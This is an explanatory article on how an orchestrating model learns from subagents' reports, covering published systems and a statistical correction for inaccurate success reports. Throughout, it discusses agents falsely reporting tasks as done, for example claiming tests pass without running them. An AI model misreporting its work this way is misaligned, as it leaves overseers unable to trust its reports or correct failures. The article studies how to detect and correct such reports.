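# How a Strategic AI Model Learns from the Success and Failure Reports of Tactical Agents

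## How a strategic model learns from the reports of tactical agents

Many systems built on large language models divide work between two levels. A strategic model reads the overall goal, breaks it into pieces and assigns them. Tactical agents, which are models that can use tools such as a command line or a web browser, carry out one piece each and send back a report containing a status, a summary or a claimed result. Papers also call the upper level an orchestrator, planner or main agent, and the lower level an executor, worker or subagent. In the IBM explainer *What are hierarchical AI agents?*, Belcic and Stryker compare the arrangement to a company with executives, middle managers and staff. Some systems have a middle tier that consolidates the agents' reports before passing them up.

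The system learns from its work only if the strategic model reviews the tactical agents' reports, works out why some assignments succeeded and others failed, and makes a lasting change to how it assigns work. This is difficult because the strategic model did not do the work and saw little of it, so it has to learn largely from what the tactical agents tell it.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a software company gives a strategic model a long list of bugs and a pool of coding agents. The model can use whole-bug assignment, where one agent finds the faulty code, changes it and runs the tests, or split assignment, where one agent finds the fault and writes a note on its location for a second agent, who writes the repair. Split assignment gives each agent a shorter job than whole-bug assignment, which keeps everything learned about the bug with one agent, but information may be lost in the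 handover. The strategic model cannot predict at the outset which method will work better, or for which bugs.

The turn begins when the model picks split assignment for, say, a fault in the login page, and writes the instructions. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to the whole loop. It treats every assignment as four choices: the instruction, the context (which earlier findings the agent gets to read), the tools, and the model that will run as the agent. The strategic model can only delegate or finish, and never works on the code or the web itself. The choice of context alone affected accuracy on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The system answered 96% correctly when the strategic model selected what to pass on, 86% when it passed on only the instruction, and 84% when it passed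 on everything.

As each tactical agent works, it leaves a trace, the full record of its prompts, commands and tool outputs. Traces grow long quickly; Ruan and colleagues allowed an agent up to 50 steps per assignment. A strategic model that read every trace in full would soon have little room left for planning, so the agents condense what they report. *Orchestral AI* (2026), which presents a software framework for such systems, lists as an advantage that a subagent sifts through irrelevant material and returns only the essentials. In the bug-fixing version of AOrchestra, a coding agent ends its run with a status of "done" or "partial" and a short message. A separate model then reads the trace and lists which requirements the agent met and which remain.

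Next the strategic model must combine the reports, which is harder than collecting them. One agent may report finding the login fault and the other may report fixing it, while users still cannot log in. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for models in the strategic role, gives a model credit for checking its helpers' outputs against one another before relying on any of them.

After the agents have worked on a number of bugs, the strategic model reflects on the results by explaining them and writing down what to change. It might conclude that split assignment fails on bugs that spread over several files, because the note tends to mention only one of them. To reach a conclusion like this, it has to solve a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which decision, at which level, caused the result. The login repair may have failed because the bug should have stayed with one agent,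 because the agent looking for the fault was careless, or because the bug was too hard for any arrangement of agents. The model can't tell from one failure which of these explanations is right.

The conclusion becomes a lesson, stored in a memory that the strategic model consults before it assigns work. The next time a bug spans several files, the model retrieves the lesson and gives the whole bug to one agent. A correct lesson helps the agents fix more bugs, but the model may be slow to detect a wrong one because it has stopped trying the alternative and so receives no more reports on it.

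### What can travel upward

A tactical agent, or the software around it, can send up six kinds of signal:

- Pass or fail: the tests for the bug succeed or they do not.
- Partial score: a number in between, such as the share of tests that succeed.
- Status code: a label from a fixed list, such as "done" or "partial".
- Written summary: a few sentences on what the agent did and found.
- Diagnosis: an explanation of why an attempt failed, perhaps with a remedy.
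- Full trace: every prompt, command and output, unabridged.

The list runs roughly from least to most detail, but who produces the signal also matters. A pass from a test suite that the agent cannot edit is an outcome signal, meaning evidence that does not rest on the agent's own account. If the agent itself returns "done", the strategic model has only a claim. A claim of success on a task that failed is a false success, and Ruan and colleagues evidently expected some. They gave the strategic model a template for cases where an agent claims to have finished but skipped a requirement, which has the model send out a new agent with a list of what the last one missed. In their bug-fixing version, the strategic model decides whether to submit a repair based on the agent's status and the tests the agent ran, and the official tests run only after it has submitted.

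### What reflection can change

Reflection can change the stored lessons, the harness or the model's weights. Lessons are the easiest to change because they are only text. Ruan and colleagues stored theirs as a block of strategy in the strategic model's instructions. In each of five rounds, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the pass rate, the cost and summaries of six runs and proposed a rewrite, and whichever version balanced accuracy and cost better went on to the next round. On GAIA, accuracy rose from 72.12% to 75.15% and the average cost of a task fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The gain in accuracy is only five questions out of 165, which could easily be luck. The fall in cost, which was the main aim of the rewriting, is better evidence that the rewriting helped.

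A store can hold numbers as well. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) describes a system that keeps a profile of each tactical agent, with an estimate *p* of its competence in each domain, and updates the estimate after every task:

*p* ← *p* + 0.1 (*r* − *p*)

Here *r* is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. If an agent's estimate for code generation is 0.5, it rises to 0.55 after a success and falls to 0.45 after a failure, so the estimate reflects roughly the last ten tasks. The strategic model uses it when delegating later tasks. Such a profile can show that an agent often fails at a kind of work, but not why.

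The harness is the code around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and may do. In the bug-fixing example, the company, or a model with permission to edit that code, could make the harness reject any "done" report that lacks a test log. A model can't ignore a check in the code the way it can ignore a written lesson. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a tactical agent that needs a harness change during a task returns control to the strategic model and waits for the change. This helps with the current task, but it becomes learning only if the change stays in place for later tasks.

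Training sets the numbers inside a model, called weights. Ruan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 2,000 recorded runs of a stronger model in the strategic role, and its accuracy on GAIA rose from 56.97% to 68.48%. However, the small model learned by copying the stronger one, not from the failures of its own subordinates. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, comes closer to that. *SearchSwarm* (2026) cites a system from the Kimi Team that trains the main agent this way and keeps the subagents' weights frozen. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) instead trains one shared set of weights for both levels, judges the main agent's delegation by the final outcome, and treats each subagent report as the natural unit of credit assignment. All of these methods store what the model learns in its weights rather than in text that someone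 could read, dispute or delete.

### Replanning, and reflection on one's own work

Much of what papers describe as learning from feedback lasts only until the task ends. In one example that Ruan and colleagues follow in detail, the question is how many figures in a museum's set of Chinese zodiac animals have a visible hand. The strategic model first sent an agent to the wrong catalogue numbers. The agent reported that these were unrelated drawings, and the next instruction ruled them out. On the fifth attempt the agent ran out of time, but it had already noted that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves. The strategic model passed this on, and after ten attempts it gave the correct answer, 11. The reports changed its decisions, but nothing in this sequence would help it with a different question the next day. To learn across tasks, the model has to keep something from earlier ones.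 *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) frames the problem as an agent working through a stream of tasks, where its experience on the earlier ones affects how it solves the later ones.

An agent that reflects on its own run can go back to its commands and their outputs, whereas a strategic model often has only a condensed version of the run, which the agent being judged may have written. For example, if a coding agent reports "done, tests pass" without having run the tests, it can find the omission in its own trace, but the strategic model cannot detect it from the report. Results from self-reflection therefore apply only partly to the two-level case, and they probably overstate how well a strategic model can learn from reports.

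### Origins

The two-level idea predates language models. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) set up a hierarchy in which managers learned what tasks to set and sub-managers learned to carry them out. A manager rewarded its subordinates for obeying an order, even a mistaken one. It needed information only on whether they had met the order's conditions and at what cost, and it learned from an outcome only if they had obeyed.

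Thirty years later, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) stored what an agent learned in written text instead of in the model's weights. An actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component turns the score and the trace into a short written reflection, which the actor reads before it tries the same task again. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, one agent failed to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It wrote a note to go to the desk with the lamp first, and succeeded on the second trial. With such notes and repeated trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks.

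Shinn and colleagues also tested the method's parts separately on the 50 hardest problems of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With tests but no written reflection it still solved 60%, with reflection but no tests it solved 52%, and with both it solved 68%. Eight points is only four problems, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that cannot tell whether it has failed will keep "repairing" code that works. The agent wrote these tests itself, which proved a weakness on MBPP, a second programming benchmark. There, 16.3% of the Python solutions that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and the method did slightly worse than plain GPT-4 (77.1% against 80.1%).

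In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) kept the lessons for use on later tasks. Their agent first collects successes and failures on a set of training tasks. A model then compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or looks for what several successes have in common, and uses what it finds to add, rewrite, or vote up or down general lessons on a list. Each new lesson starts with a count of two, which votes raise or lower, and is removed if the count reaches zero. This helps guard against lessons drawn from a lucky run. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, against 28% for the same kind of agent without the lessons or the stored examples of past successes.

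When Zhao and colleagues added the agent's own written reflections to the evidence from which the model drew its lessons, the success rate fell to 29%, and almost all of the benefit was lost. They suspect that some of the reflections were hallucinated and misled the model. If so, an agent's explanation of its failure can be worse than no explanation, even when the failure itself is certain.

### How much of the loop the evidence covers

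In both Reflexion and ExpeL, the agent that did the work also learned from it. Most studies test one link of the loop, often with a single agent in both roles, and even those with a planner and an executor may involve little real reporting. *Retrieval-Augmented Hierarchical in-Context Reinforcement Learning and Hindsight Modular Reflections for Task Planning* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates reflection on the sequence of goals from reflection on the actions taken towards each goal. The language model examines the record of the work so far and judges whether a goal is complete, and its yes or no is passed between the levels.

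*H²R* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also keeps planning lessons separate from execution lessons. At test time, its executor signals when a subgoal is complete or invalid, and the planner then sets a new one. But the same model plays every role. Ye and colleagues also feared that poor subgoals would spoil the runs, so the planner passed on each task undivided while it gathered experience. Afterwards, a model inferred from the traces which subgoals the agent had in effect achieved, and the researchers assumed that the executor had carried them out successfully. The lessons about dividing work therefore come from runs in which the planner did not divide the tasks and the executor could not have made a false report.

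AOrchestra is closer to the company with its list of bugs, because it has separate agents and real reports. Ruan and colleagues tested it with learning switched off on 100 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, and it solved 82% with Gemini-3-Flash at both levels. In both of their learning experiments, one rewriting the strategy and the other training the small model, they measured results only on GAIA questions.

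## What theory says can be learned from outcome reports

A strategic model that compares two ways of assigning work usually starts by counting the successes agents report under each, then sends more work to the arrangement with the higher count. These reports may not match the actual outcomes, which are what the model needs to compare. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the economics term "principal" for a model in this position. A principal assigns work and observes what comes back, while the agents act on local information that the principal lacks.

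A small statistical model shows how inaccurate the counts can be. It treats each report as an imperfect measurement, much as an epidemiologist treats a medical test result.

### Reports as a noisy measurement

The model needs three numbers. The true success rate *p* is the share of tasks that succeed. The false-success rate *a* is the share of failed tasks that agents report as successes, and the false-failure rate *b* is the share of successful tasks that they report as failures.

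Reported successes then come from two places. Real successes make up a share *p* of all tasks, and agents report all of them except the share *b*, which contributes *p*(1 − *b*). Failures make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and agents pass off a share *a* of them as successes, which contributes *a*(1 − *p*). Adding the two and regrouping gives the reported success rate *q*:

*q* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)

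If every task failed, the reported success rate would still be *a*. Each percentage-point increase in the true success rate raises the reported rate by only 1 − *a* − *b* percentage points.

Suppose the software company with the long list of bugs tries whole-bug assignment on 200 bugs and split assignment on another 200. The numbers here are invented for illustration; benchmarks that compare agents' claims with real outcomes provide measured ones. Under whole-bug assignment, agents fix 70% of the bugs and wrongly report fixing 10% of the rest. Under split assignment, they fix 55%. The second agent repairs the place named in the note and often assumes that was the whole fault, so it reports half of its failures as fixes. No agent reports a failure after a real fix, so *b* is 0.

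| | Whole-bug assignment | Split assignment |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate *p* | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| False-success rate *a* | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Bugs really fixed | 140 | 110 |
| Failures reported as fixes | 6 | 45 |
| Reported fixes, of 200 | 146 (73%) | 155 (77.5%) |

Split assignment's actual success rate is 15 points lower, but its reported success rate is 4.5 points higher. With the other numbers held fixed, its reported rate is higher whenever its false-success rate is above 40%.

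More reports of the same kind will not correct the mistake. Luck would put whole-bug assignment ahead in the reports about 15% of the time with 200 bugs on each side, but less than 0.1% of the time with 2,000. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of *q*, which is the wrong quantity, so the strategic model only becomes more confident in the wrong answer. A running competence score like the one in MetaCogAgent has the same weakness if it is based on agents' claims instead of checked results. It would stay around 0.73 for one arrangement and 0.775 for the other.

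The false-success rate also affects how reliable a single report is. Under whole-bug assignment, 140 of the 146 claimed fixes are real, or 96%. Under split assignment, 110 of 155 are real, or 71%, so if the strategic model kept claimed successes as examples to imitate, almost three in ten would be failures. Reported failures are all genuine here because *b* is 0, but agents under split assignment report only 45 of their 90 failures, so the strategic model cannot reflect on the other 45.

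If both arrangements instead have a false-success rate of 0.50, the reported success rates become 85% and 77.5%. The ranking is right again, but the gap shrinks from 15 points to 7.5. With truthful reports, the company would need about 160 bugs per arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With these reports, it needs about 420, or 2.6 times as many. Equal error rates therefore slow learning, while unequal ones can lead the model to learn the wrong ranking.

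When agents make both kinds of error, the reported success rates of good and bad strategies are also closer together than the true rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. For *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

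A ranking can also flip with real data. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Mistral Large was far worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when grading Gemma (1 − *a* − *b* = 0.09) than when grading Qwen (0.38). The error came from an outside grader rather than an agent describing its own work, but the arithmetic is the same.

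### Correcting the count

If the company knew *a* and *b*, it could solve the formula for the true rate:

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. To estimate the error rates, the company picks some bugs at random, runs the official tests on them and compares the results with the reports. Among the bugs that fail the tests, the share that agents reported as fixed estimates *a*. Among those that pass, the share reported as failures estimates *b*.

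For split assignment, a sample of 40 bugs would typically contain 18 failures, nine of them reported as fixes, which gives *a* = 0.50. The corrected rate is (0.775 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.55. For whole-bug assignment, it is (0.73 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.70, so the correction rightly ranks whole-bug assignment ahead of split assignment. Lee and colleagues simulated the procedure with 1,000 judged answers and 200 checked ones. Their corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

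Dividing by 1 − *a* − *b* magnifies every error in the numerator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) restates the formula for the resulting uncertainty. Suppose the company has 200 reports and 40 further checked bugs for each arrangement. For whole-bug assignment, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 7 if the company ignored the reports and counted successes among the 40 checked bugs. For split assignment, where agents misreport half of their failures, the standard errors are 12 and 8 points, so the company would do better to ignore the reports than to correct them this way.

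The correction therefore helps least where the reports are worst. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat using the same human labels for direct evaluation. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Fiedler favours a different estimator, PPI++, which gives the judge's grades less weight as they become less informative and relies on the checked sample alone when they carry no information.

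The correction fails completely when *a* + *b* = 1. Edwards and colleagues point out that a test that is equally likely to come back positive for the sick and the healthy gives no information about how many are sick. An agent that always answers "done" is such a test, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

A small checked sample can make the correction unreliable. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The false-positive rate used in the correction was based on one wrong result among 32 uninfected people, and the standard error of 3.7 points was larger than the corrected estimate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the error rates for a set of film recommendations from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

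A company that wants to compare strategies has to check enough reports under each one, because using one pair of error rates for every strategy can make the comparison more misleading. In the bug example, agents reported 51 of the 150 failures as fixes across both arrangements, a pooled rate of 0.34. With that rate, the correction gives 59% for whole-bug assignment and 66% for split assignment, so the gap in the wrong direction widens from 4.5 points to almost 7. Using one pair of rates in Fiedler's biology comparison widened the gap from 12.7 points in the wrong direction to 33. Separate rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, so it was no longer misleading, but its interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful.

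The company also has to keep checking, because the false-success rate can change. Suppose the rate under split assignment rises from 0.50 to 0.70 after the company takes its sample, perhaps because a new version of the agent writes more confident summaries. Agents still fix 55% of the bugs, but they now report 86.5% as fixed. Correcting with the old value of *a* gives a fix rate of 73%, so split assignment again looks better than whole-bug assignment.

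Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the true success rate changes, provided that the error rates *a* and *b* stay constant. This is encouraging for a system that learns, since learning should change the true success rate. It is much less certain that the error rates will stay constant. New instructions, a harder mix of bugs or a change of model could all shift them, and a strategic model that favours whatever earns the most reported successes will tend to favour agents that overclaim. Published uses of the correction often have to assume constant error rates without verifying them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates its classifier's error rates on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, applies them to 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption among its limitations.

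### Plan or execution

Even if the company solves all of these problems and knows exactly how many tasks succeed, the strategic model may still be unable to learn whether failures come from the plans or from the agents. Suppose a task succeeds only if the plan is sound and the agents carry it out correctly, and that these two conditions are independent. Then 40% of tasks succeed whether 80% of plans are sound and agents execute 50% of them correctly, or 50% are sound and agents execute 80% correctly. In the first case, the company needs better agents or clearer instructions. In the second, it needs to divide the work differently, since better agents would not fix the unsound plans. The company cannot distinguish these cases using pass-or-fail results for whole tasks, however many it collects.

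Reports on each subgoal can. Of every 100 tasks:

| | 80% sound plans, 50% correct execution | 50% sound plans, 80% correct execution |
|---|---|---|
| All subgoals met, task succeeds | 40 | 40 |
| All subgoals met, task fails | 10 | 40 |
| Some subgoal not met | 50 | 20 |

The share of tasks in which every subgoal was met measures the quality of execution, and the share of those tasks that succeeded measures the quality of the plans. If every subgoal was met in 50 of 100 tasks and 40 of those 50 succeeded, execution quality is 50% and plan quality is 80%. If every subgoal was met in 80 tasks and 40 of those succeeded, execution quality is 80% and plan quality is 50%. Dayan and Hinton's managers used the same separation when they learned from an outcome only if their subordinates had obeyed.

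The separation depends on truthful subgoal reports. If agents in the company with good plans and poor execution report half of their 50 botched executions as complete, the strategic model counts 75 tasks with every subgoal met, of which 40 succeeded. It then estimates that execution is 75% reliable and that only 53% of its plans are sound, which is close to the opposite of the truth. The false reports shift blame from the agents to the planner, which may then rewrite plans that were fine. Plans and execution also affect each other, since a vague plan is harder to carry out, but the table doesn't account for this.

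Errors passed from one agent to the next can make later agents look less skilled than they are. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b keep the running balance of a ledger, with a fresh agent taking over after every five transactions and starting from its predecessor's note. Some transactions were fees, set as a percentage of the current balance, so once a balance was wrong, every later fee was wrong too, even if the agent calculated it perfectly. Agents got 7% of the fees wrong in the first ten transactions and 72% after the fiftieth. When the balance an agent received was correct, it made an error on 5 of 91 early fees and 3 of 55 late ones, so skill did not decline. A strategic model that judged each agent by its final figure would have blamed the late agents for errors they inherited. Anchan and Sen avoided this for the other transactions by checking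 whether each step changed the balance by the right amount.

### What a summary can preserve

To see that an agent inherited its mistake, the strategic model needs to know what the agent received as well as what it produced, and a short report may leave that out. The data-processing inequality sets a limit on what any report can hold. It applies to a chain of three things: a fact *Y*, such as why the login repair failed; a trace *C*, which contains evidence about *Y*; and a report *M*, which the agent writes from the trace alone. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For such a chain,

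*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

The two sides are equal only if the report keeps all the information about *Y* that is in the trace. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a version of this argument in terms of decisions. Someone with the full trace can decide at least as well as someone with only the report, because they could write the same report from the trace and apply the same decision rule to it.

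However long the strategic model reflects on a report, it cannot recover what the agent left out, such as whether the agent really ran the tests. It needs outside evidence, which it can get by opening the traces or running the tests itself. *PACE* (2026) lists external tools and sandboxed execution among the circumstances in which several agents can get around the bound.

The inequality compares ideal readers, but language models read long documents imperfectly. Tran and Kiela represent this by giving the model a degraded version of the trace, in which some of the evidence is hard to recover. Neither the degraded trace nor the report holds more information than the full trace, but the inequality doesn't determine which of the two holds more. In their experiments on questions that require several facts, a single agent did about as well as a chain of agents passing messages. With 500 tokens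 of thinking allowed to each system, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct across models and benchmarks, and the chain averaged 37.6%. The contexts in these questions are short, so a single agent has little to lose track of.

The ledger task gave the opposite result. Anchan and Sen let the model process twelve transactions and then continue with five more, either in the same conversation or from a note. Excluding fees, it got 5.2% of the next steps wrong with the full history and 2.0% wrong with a note of about 180 tokens. The note contained only information already in the history, but the model used it better because its context was about 1,600 tokens instead of 6,200. On ledgers of 100 transactions, a single agent never reached the correct final balance in 100 attempts, while the chain of agents with notes reached it ten times.

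How far this carries over to a strategic model depends on how the model uses the report. Anchan and Sen knew what the next agent would need, so they told each agent exactly what to put in its note: the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. But neither the strategic model nor the agent writing the report can identify in advance which detail will explain a failure. The ledger result is therefore better evidence that short notes help agents continue work than that they help a model diagnose failures.

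The skill of the summariser matters as well as the length of the summary. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) compared summaries by two models of the same family. The 7-billion-parameter model's summaries were 4.6 times as concise as the 1.5-billion-parameter model's and carried 5.5 times as much information about the source per token. Across the study's datasets, information per token strongly predicted how well a second model performed with the summary. But this measure counts any information about the source, so a summary could score well while omitting that the agent skipped the tests.

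A strategic model that can go back to the traces may not need the report's explanation. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) analyses a coordinator that receives short reports from specialists and can reopen the source records before it commits to a plan. Such a coordinator can use a report to make a decision immediately or to choose what to read next. In the bug example, "no test log" explains little about a failed repair, but the strategic model can use it to choose which of 200 traces to open first.

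## Experiments with planners that write lessons from outcomes

After a strategic model has read the right traces, it still has to turn them into lessons that improve its next plans. Ye and colleagues tested one method, H²R (Hierarchical Hindsight Reflection), which keeps separate stores of lessons for the planner and the executor. Its forerunner, RAHL (Sun and colleagues, 2024), separated reflection on goals from reflection on actions.

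Ye and colleagues wanted two stores because a lesson about a whole task brings irrelevant advice into the next one. In their example, an agent that has learned to clean a pan and place it on the countertop must now cool some lettuce and place it there. The advice about placing things still applies, but the advice about cleaning is a distraction.

### How H²R turns traces into lessons

The agent first attempts a set of training tasks and retries the ones it fails, as in Reflexion. Because the planner does not yet divide the tasks, every trace is one continuous run by the executor. H²R then works through pairs of traces, each with one success and one failure at the same task.

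Suppose the agent put the pan on the countertop unwashed in one run and failed, then washed it in a later run and succeeded. A model reads both traces and infers which subgoals the agent achieved in each. It lists finding, washing and placing the pan for the successful run, but only finding and placing it for the failed one.

The model then compares the two runs to explain why one succeeded and the other failed. ExpeL also uses this technique, called contrastive reflection. Both runs attempted the same task, so its difficulty cannot explain the difference, and the model has fewer causes to consider than if it had only the failed run. In the example, the missing wash stands out. The model records its conclusions in a fixed-size list of planning insights, which it edits and votes on as in ExpeL.

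Two runs usually differ in several ways, though, and some of the differences don't affect the outcome. If the agent also took another route through the kitchen, this pair alone isn't enough to tell whether the route or the washing led to success. The votes should help over many pairs, because the successful runs will keep including washing but not that route.

Next, the model writes lessons for the executor. It divides the successful trace into segments, one for each subgoal, and compares each segment with the failed trace. The failed trace isn't divided, so the model has to find the relevant part itself. From the segment about washing, it might conclude that the agent should carry the pan to the sink before trying to clean it. The model adds these lessons to a second list, which it edits in the same way as the first.

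Each entry in the planner's store contains a task description, the sequence of subgoals that succeeded, and the planning insights that a model judges relevant to the task. Each entry in the executor's store contains one subgoal, the part of the trace that achieved it, and the relevant execution insights. On a new task, the planner retrieves the entries with the most similar task descriptions, and the executor retrieves those with subgoals most similar to its current one. Neither can read the other's store. Because each executor entry covers a single subgoal, an executor that has to put the lettuce on the countertop can retrieve the steps for placing the pan without those for washing it.

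### What the two stores added

Ye and colleagues compared H²R with ExpeL and with ReAct, a method in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting and keeps no memory of earlier tasks. They ran the comparison on ALFWorld, the simulated household, and PDDLGame, a set of planning games that includes one about mixing cocktails. H²R used Qwen3-235B for every role. The table gives the success rates.

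| | ALFWorld | PDDLGame |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| ExpeL | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| H²R | 75.9% | 80.5% |
| H²R without planning memory | not tested | 52.8% |
| H²R without execution memory | not tested | 61.1% |

H²R beat ReAct by almost 30 points in ALFWorld, but ExpeL achieved most of that gain with a single list of lessons. H²R's separate stores added 3.5 points over ExpeL in ALFWorld and 8.3 in PDDLGame.

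The test set was too small to establish gaps of that size. Ye and colleagues describe using three held-out test episodes per environment and averaging the results over three runs. Nine attempts cannot produce a rate of 72.2% or 80.5%, so an "episode" presumably covers several tasks. Every PDDLGame rate matches, within rounding, a whole number of successes out of 36, which would fit twelve tasks attempted three times each. If so, H²R succeeded 29 times and ExpeL 26 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

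Removing either memory store made H²R perform worse than ReAct, which has no memory. The likely reason is that dividing a task itself hurts performance. ReAct handles each task in one run, whereas H²R without planning memory still has to split the task, and its planner must do so without experience. Ye and colleagues kept the planner from dividing tasks during training to avoid this problem. Without execution memory, the planner can use outlines that worked before, but the executor receives subgoals with no examples of how to achieve them. If this explanation is right, the stores partly make up for problems that dividing the task creates.

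To test it, Ye and colleagues would have needed to run the same planner and executor with both stores empty. That run would show how much the division alone hurts performance, and whether having one store is worse than having none, which could happen if the planner's lessons assume skills that the executor lacks. The shortfall against ReAct may also be partly due to chance. Out of 36 attempts, H²R without planning memory would have succeeded 19 times and ReAct 24 times. The fall from 29 to 19 when the planning store was removed is harder to attribute to chance.

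The experiment removed each store's examples and lessons together, so even that fall does not show that the planner's written lessons helped. The planner may have gained more from seeing a sequence of subgoals that had worked than from reading the lessons.

Ye and colleagues assume that the executor carried out every inferred subgoal, because these subgoals come from actions the agent actually performed. The assumption is fairly safe for a successful run, since the task is unlikely to have succeeded if a necessary step had failed. It is riskier for a failed run, because it leaves only the plan to blame. Poor execution may then lead the planner to rewrite a good plan, just as false subgoal reports can.

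### A planner that records failures as it works

H²R reflects on a task only after it ends, but a planner can also record failures during the task, as Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025) showed in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*. Their system, HIMA, plays StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies without seeing the whole map. Its three tactical agents are small models trained on professional players' recorded games, and each favours a different kind of army. Each agent proposes a sequence of actions for the next three minutes and gives its reasons. A strategic planner, GPT-4o-mini, looks for agreements and conflicts between the proposals, weighs the reasons and issues a single plan.

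When an action fails, the planner's next prompt includes a message explaining why. In one example, the planner ordered a Carrier, a warship, without having the Fleet Beacon building it requires. After receiving the failure message, the planner followed one agent's proposal almost exactly but put a Fleet Beacon first. The planner also replans if more than ten enemy units come into view, dropping its current plan and asking the agents for new proposals.

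The message about the Carrier solves the credit assignment problem for the planner. The game software checks whether each action is possible and names what is missing, so the planner does not have to work out whether the action failed or why. A failed software repair rarely comes with such a clear explanation. The tactical agents never see the message because their input contains only the current state of the game, so they may propose the same impossible action again, and the planner has to correct it each time. Ahn and colleagues designed the feedback for immediate adaptation within a match, and they do not describe any memory that would carry failures into the next match.

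The experiments show that much of HIMA's strength comes from combining different agents. The table gives win rates with HIMA playing the Protoss race against the game's built-in computer opponent, which plays Zerg at level 7 of 10.

| Configuration | Games won |
|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter agent, no planner | 15% |
| The same agent with the planner | 20% |
| Three 1.5-billion-parameter agents with the planner | 82% |

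The win rate also depended on how the researchers made the agents differ from one another. It fell to 40% when they grouped the training games by how quickly players advanced instead of by type of army, and to zero when they grouped them by opening moves. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of small model for the agents. Replacing the agents' model with either of two others gave a win rate of 85%, whereas using Qwen-3 8B as the planner gave 15%.

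None of these experiments removed only the record of failures. The closest comparison tested the single agent with and without the whole planner, which presumably included the failure messages, and the planner added one win in 20 games. A 20-minute match also involved only about 11 calls to the models, so a recorded failure could improve few later plans. HIMA therefore shows how a planner can use a failure message but does not measure how much the message helps.

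### When there are only failures to learn from

Contrastive reflection compares a failure with a success, but the hardest tasks may not produce any successes. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents learn without any successes. The first author is Weixiang Zhao, not Andrew Zhao of ExpeL.

The researchers tested ten models across three systems: ReasoningBank, which stores lessons in a memory; SkillOpt, which edits a document of skills; and Evo-Harness, which adds guidance to the harness. The tasks covered household chores, customer service, web navigation and online shopping. Each model worked one by one through tasks that it had failed in all three earlier attempts. It updated its lessons only after failures, but the researchers never gave it a score, a correct answer or a statement that it had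 failed.

Zhao and colleagues measured repair by giving the model one more attempt at a failed task after the update. They measured generalisation on separate tasks that the model had never seen. Models repaired some of their failures but usually improved little on the new tasks, and some got worse:

- On four websites, models using ReasoningBank repaired between 3.5% and 15.4% of failed tasks, but most finished no better on new tasks than they had started.
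- On one of those sites, a discussion forum, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repaired 11.1% of its failures while its successes on new tasks fell from 15 of 27 to 13.
- In online shopping, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score with Evo-Harness fell from 31.06 to 23.79 out of 100.
- Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt was an exception, and its shopping score rose from 21.64 to 32.18.

A longer stream of 800 household tasks did not produce sustained gains either. The forum result could be noise because it comes from only 27 test tasks, but the same pattern appeared across many models and environments.

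Some of the repairs may also be luck. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row, as happened with these tasks before the retry. It would still have a one in ten chance of solving the task on the next attempt without any lesson. The low repair rates on the four websites are therefore weak evidence that the lessons worked.

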